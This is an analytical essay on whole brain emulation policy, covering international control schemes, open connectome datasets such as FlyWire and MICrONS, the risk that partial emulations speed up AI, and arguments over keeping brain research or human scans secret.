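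A single international emulation project would be the most far-reaching option, but a similar proposal has failed before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Waltz finds it surprising that anyone expected otherwise, since the plan required the Soviet Union to trust a scheme designed by a country that was ahead of it. This suggests founding a joint emulation project while nobody has much of a lead. That is the case now but may not be in fifteen years.

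The members would still have to stop one another from misusing the emulation. They could split the digital keys among five states, so that it could run only if at least three agreed. Suppose that each state has an independent 10% chance of wanting to misuse it. The risk of misuse is then 10% if one state holds the emulation, 41% if all five have the full files, and 0.9% if three must agree. The last figure is too low, because three allies may share a motive and the state that hosts the machines might copy the emulation while it is running. Sagan recommends a similar separation for nuclear weapons, with small arsenals and components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

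A joint project could also break up. Its members would leave with the same knowledge and a new grievance, so they would start a race with similar abilities and high enmity, the most dangerous combination in the model. A treaty would need to settle in advance who keeps the files after a breakup, and perhaps require the members to destroy them.

Simultaneous release avoids the need for lasting cooperation. A leading project would promise to give every state the code and the same set of scans on a fixed date, whether or not it had gained an advantage by then. To make the promise hard to break, it could deposit encrypted files abroad at regular intervals and divide the keys among several governments, which could open the files together on that date. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, since they could get the code and scans by waiting. The leader could still use its emulations until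 then, so a long delay would bring back the fear of a takeover, but a short one would leave little time for safety work.

This proposal would work only if holders could protect their computers afterwards, a condition that Eckersley and Sandberg attach to openness in general. It also would not change the seven-to-one difference in chips. States that wanted a more equal start would need a treaty limiting the number of copies each could run. At present such a treaty would be easier to enforce, because an emulation would fill a building and be easy to count. If an emulation ever fits on fifteen chips, inspectors would have to search ordinary offices to enforce the same treaty.

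## Open brain research today and the case for secrecy

Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but researchers already publish most of the work that might lead to an emulation. Anyone can download wiring maps of a fly's brain and of small pieces of mouse and human cortex, though none of these maps can run as a mind. Some people want researchers to keep parts of this work secret, mainly because it could help companies build dangerous AI long before anyone can emulate a person.

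### What is already public

| Resource | What it holds | Who may use it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from one female fly | Anyone, for non-commercial purposes | Measured connection strengths, learning rules, and the nerve cord that controls the body |
| MICrONS | 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses from a mouse's visual cortex, with recordings of about 75,000 neurons at work | Anyone | 99.8% of the mouse's neurons |
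| H01 | 16,000 neurons and about 150 million synapses from a human cortex | Anyone | All but 0.00007% of the brain |
| OpenWorm | Code that simulates a worm with 302 neurons, and its body | Anyone | Measured connection strengths and learning rules |
| Files from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* | 24 datasets with 2,086 data points, and a cost calculator | Anyone | Any brain to run |

FlyWire has separate rules for published data and work in progress. Any laboratory that studies fly brains can apply to see the corrected neurons immediately, but its members need permission from the laboratories that identified those cells to present them. The public file, *FlyWire Whole-brain Connectome Connectivity Data* (2024), combines four data releases. For example, one group located the synapses, and another predicted which chemical messenger each synapse uses.

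Eon Systems built its virtual fly of March 2026 on Shiu's model, which uses FlyWire's wiring. The model has more than 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Carboncopies reports that the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts that neuroscientists asked how the model could control a body without a nerve cord, and where the data were. One of Eon's founders has since called the fly a partial upload. Open data let a small company assemble the parts within two years and helped outsiders see that it had claimed too much.

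A wiring diagram achieves little on its own, as work on the worm shows. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes the most advanced worm simulation, BAAIWorm, as able to move in basic ways but not to learn. The simulation also doesn't represent any particular worm.

The files that Zanichelli and colleagues released describe the work of emulating a brain rather than a brain itself. They list what each method costs and how much computing each kind of model needs, and anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the budget. The files could help a government plan a secret project as easily as they help a university plan an open one, but the numbers come mostly from published papers.

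The H01 tissue came from a woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach a damaged area deeper in the brain. The researchers released the data without her name, and a cubic millimetre is far too little tissue to emulate a person. A scan of a whole brain would be much more sensitive, but some of the usual protections might not cover it. US federal rules on human-subjects research and the European Union's main privacy law apply only to living people. Because present methods scan the brain after death, both might treat the scan as information about a dead person, even if a computer could run it.

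### The danger of getting halfway

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a finished human emulation would have roughly human values and might make itself intelligent enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But its author worries about the research that has to come first.

A *partial emulation* is a working model of some part or function of the brain that falls short of a whole person. The term is used broadly here, so even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron would count if it captured something that makes brains powerful.

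The author argues that partial emulations will come first because some parts of the brain are much harder to model than others. Electrical signals last milliseconds, and scientists understand them fairly well. The changes in gene activity and cell shape that support learning take hours or days, and scientists can't yet follow them across an intact brain. A project will therefore have useful models of some parts years before it can emulate a whole person. AI companies are better than neuroscientists at turning such models into products, and they don't need the parts that would make the result humane. The author thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and that only a complete emulation makes it safer.

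Suppose a project emulates a mouse as a step towards emulating a human. An AI company could copy the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it on any task, while the emulation project would still be years from producing an emulated person who could help.

Projects may also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. If nobody can measure how a neuron changes over a day, a team can train an artificial network to stand in for those changes and keep whichever version works. But many learning rules might work, and few of them would match the human one. The resulting emulation could behave like the volunteer for thirty seconds and then gradually stop resembling them. The team would also have shown AI companies how to turn incomplete brain data into a capable machine.

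A team could avoid this by leaving out the slow changes, but its emulation could not then form lasting memories. The author thinks an emulated person who stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. A commenter asked how long copies would have to last for large teams of them to do important research. The author doubted that half an hour would be long enough, found five to ten hours more plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough.

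Partial emulations might be enough for other jobs. The guards in Shulman's proposal return to a saved state after every eight-hour shift, so they wouldn't need to form lasting memories. Copies of an emulation that stayed accurate for a single day could staff a secret police force. Partial emulations could therefore also increase the danger of domination, even if no AI company used them.

### Could a project keep its work secret?

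In principle, a closed project could do all the research itself and reveal nothing until it had emulated a complete person. The essay calls this implausible because the work is too large and difficult for a small isolated group. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at its peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. If 2,000 people knew the method and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of keeping it secret for that year would be about 14%.

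A project could reduce that risk by limiting how many people know the whole method. But staff would still take what they had learned to their next jobs, and rivals gain something just from knowing that an approach works.

SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company developing brain-inspired AI that it hopes will use much less electricity than language models do. One of its neuroscientists has said that it wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish's interest in this algorithm supports the author's claim that somebody would use the results of emulation research. Secrecy at one emulation project also would not stop a well-funded company from looking for the algorithm.

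### Byrnes's defence of wiring maps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agreed in the essay's comments that a project to emulate humans would probably do more harm than good. He made an exception for wiring maps and was especially enthusiastic about some of them.

Byrnes reasons that different parts of the brain matter for different purposes. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this is what an AI company would want. Other regions, including the hypothalamus, produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and concern for others. He calls these regions the "Steering Subsystem" and hopes that understanding them would help people build AI capable of kindness.

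Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would reveal much more about the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS data and atlases of gene activity for its cell types. Small laboratories could have measured most of what a large mapping project would find there. A map also shows a brain at one moment, so it may reveal what an animal has learned but not how it learns.

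The innate drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that pace, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would not explain them by itself, but it could show scientists which groups to study first.

The history of MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) gives Byrnes some support. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the project partly to find new ideas for AI. It has produced an excellent map but no well-known advance in AI. The argument that a map is only a snapshot is weaker. In September 2026 Google Research described a study that combined the wiring of a circuit in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to produce the most complete mechanistic model so far of learning in a vertebrate brain. That circuit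 is much simpler than human cortex, but the study shows that maps can help explain how brains learn.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that builders could copy a brain without understanding it. He points out that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor in the 1972 game *Pong* in real time. If brains are similar, an emulation project would have to work out their algorithms before it could succeed, which is the outcome feared in the essay.

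The author partly accepts the exception for wiring maps but distrusts the reasoning behind it. AI safety researchers have often said that their work would help safety far more than it helped anyone build powerful AI, and in the author's view the results have been bad. The author compares funders to buyers at a used car lot who should shop elsewhere because they can't tell which cars, if any, are good. Byrnes replies that funders still have to judge each case. He would require large benefits from research that speeds up AI, but he wouldn't rule it out entirely.

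They also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it further. Byrnes thinks it is more likely to arrive sooner, and doubts that anyone could stop basic research worldwide. He notes that even basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. The speed of recent AI progress makes the author's timing hard to defend. If powerful AI arrives in a few years without help from neuroscience, keeping brain research secret will have delayed it very little.

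### How a hundred million dollars becomes one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes an estimate of how much emulation research would speed up AI. Let f be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, S the amount the world spends each year on relevant neuroscience, I the new investment and T the number of years until human-level AI. Over those years neuroscience is responsible for f × T years of progress, and the new money makes up I/(S × T) of the field's spending. The investment therefore brings AI forward by

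f × T × I/(S × T) = f × I/S

years. T cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes the investment a smaller share of the total.

The memo puts S at $1–2 billion, which excludes most medical research, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. With f at 3%, AI arrives 0.0021 years sooner, or about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high one is four. (The memo's table labels these results as days for each year of waiting, but because T cancels out, they are totals.)

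The value of f is mostly a judgement. The memo reviews the major inventions in deep learning and counts those that owed something to neuroscience. A generous count puts the share at about 20% over the field's whole history, 5% over the past fifteen years and close to nothing over the past five. Spending suggests no more than about 2%, since companies would presumably put more money into neuroscience if it were a cheap source of better AI. The memo uses 3% as an average but gives zero as the single most likely value.

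This calculation treats funding emulation as no more dangerous than funding other neuroscience. According to the secrecy essay, it is much more dangerous, because emulation projects deliberately look for the rules of learning. If spending $100 million on emulation had even a 1% chance of producing a discovery that brought AI forward by two years, it would bring AI forward by about a week in expectation, roughly nine times the memo's central estimate.

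The amount spent also matters. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AI forward by about eight months. The formula probably fails at that scale, because the project would cost about twenty times what the whole field spends in a year. So the estimate is fairly reassuring about a grant for mapping mouse brains, but much less reassuring about a project large enough to emulate a human brain.

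The benefits of a small grant also look modest. By the memo's estimate, the same $100 million would shorten the wait between human-level AI and emulation by about nine days. If both figures are right, neither is a strong reason to fund or forbid the work.

### An open workshop and a call for confidentiality

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that about thirty researchers met near Oxford in May 2023 to consider whether faster progress on emulation could make AI safer. Some people had worried earlier that the neuroscience would improve AI without making it safer. There was no consensus on this, and the participants raised the worry again.

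In her talk, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety at the training programme SERI MATS, said that emulation might be useful for safety but that it was important to keep technical insights confidential, according to the summary. She also wanted people to find more cautious ways to share information about advanced technology, because she thought spreading it widely could lead to the downfall of society. The workshop did not adopt her view as a policy. Foresight Institute put recordings of the talks online.

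The participants voted for the projects they found most promising. The winner, a survey of ways to scan brains, received $3,000. Another proposal, called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life, train an artificial network to behave like that mouse, and compare the network with a scan of the mouse's brain. The team hoped to do this for about $10 million without fully understanding the neuroscience. Their plan closely resembles the gap-filling that the secrecy essay warns about, and many groups could probably try it at that price.

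Carboncopies prefers openness and invites outside collaborators to join all its research projects. Its main project is a contest to turn images of brain tissue into a working model, a step it calls "almost non-existent" today. Software generates a virtual piece of brain, and contestants try to reconstruct its workings from simulated scans. Because the organisers know completely how the virtual tissue works, they can score each attempt and explain the errors. They hope the contest will do for emulation what the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures did for computer vision. ImageNet did help that field advance quickly, so the comparison should appeal to people who want rapid progress but worry those who fear partial emulations.

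Wong wrote for Carboncopies in 2024 that emulation "in its early stages" would be open-source and that leading experts would watch it closely. That leaves open what should happen later. Carboncopies says it is also writing an ethics framework that covers fair access and informed consent. These aims could conflict, though fair access could mean letting anyone use the technology to preserve their own mind, which wouldn't require letting strangers download the result.

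### What could still stay closed

The maps of the fly brain and of a cubic millimetre of human cortex have been published and can't be withdrawn, but no one has yet scanned a complete human brain, worked out the rules by which human neurons change over days, or written software that can reliably turn a scan into a working mind.

The rules would be useful to everyone. The 2026 memo suggests that people differ mainly in their wiring, so scientists might have to work out the rules only once and could then apply them to any brain fairly cheaply. To work them out, scientists would grow neurons, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and record their chemical state. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. If a million are enough, many governments and charities could pay for them, and somebody would probably publish the results.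 If 100 million are needed, the few projects that could afford them might keep the results secret, at least for a while.

A scan of a whole person is easier to withhold because other scientists don't need that person's memories to check the method. They could test the code on animals or on the kind of virtual tissue that Carboncopies generates. Keeping the scan private would protect the person from strangers even if everything else were public.

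Secrecy would do less to limit the number of lineages if scanning became cheap. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome argued that a scan of every synapse in a human brain could cost less than $100 million. The 2026 memo puts the cost at roughly $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with an improved version of a method that swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes. At McIntyre's price, hundreds of organisations could afford to scan their own volunteers.

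Keeping scans secret also does not stop an AI company from using a published learning rule. Someone who mainly fears AI should want to withhold learning rules and models of brain regions, while someone who mainly fears that emulated people will be stolen or mistreated, or that a hundred governments will run copies of one person, should want to withhold scans. It would be consistent to publish almost all neuroscience but no scans of people.

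Sharing brain research openly now does not legally require anyone to share later work. A licence covers the version its owner released, and the owner can keep the next one private. Even the GPL, the strictest open-source licence commonly used for simulation software, generally requires a company to share its changes only if it distributes the program. A company that ran emulations on its own machines and sold their work could therefore keep its improved code secret.

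Habits and expectations may be harder to change than licences. Scientists who have spent years correcting a shared map may refuse to help a project that suddenly stops sharing its data, and public funders often require the researchers they fund to share theirs. Still, a field can publish some data and restrict the rest, as genetics does. The Human Genome Project published its reference sequence for anyone to use, while many databases of individual people's genomes require researchers to apply for access and promise to protect privacy.

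Before anyone scans a whole person, emulation researchers could adopt a similar rule, such as publishing methods and animal data but not human scans. A good reason to do this early is the danger of a race between open projects that everyone expects to become secretive just before the last step. If researchers announced the rule today, no rival would lose anything it had been counting on, whereas the same announcement from a project that had just scanned its first volunteer would look like an attempt to keep the benefits for itself.
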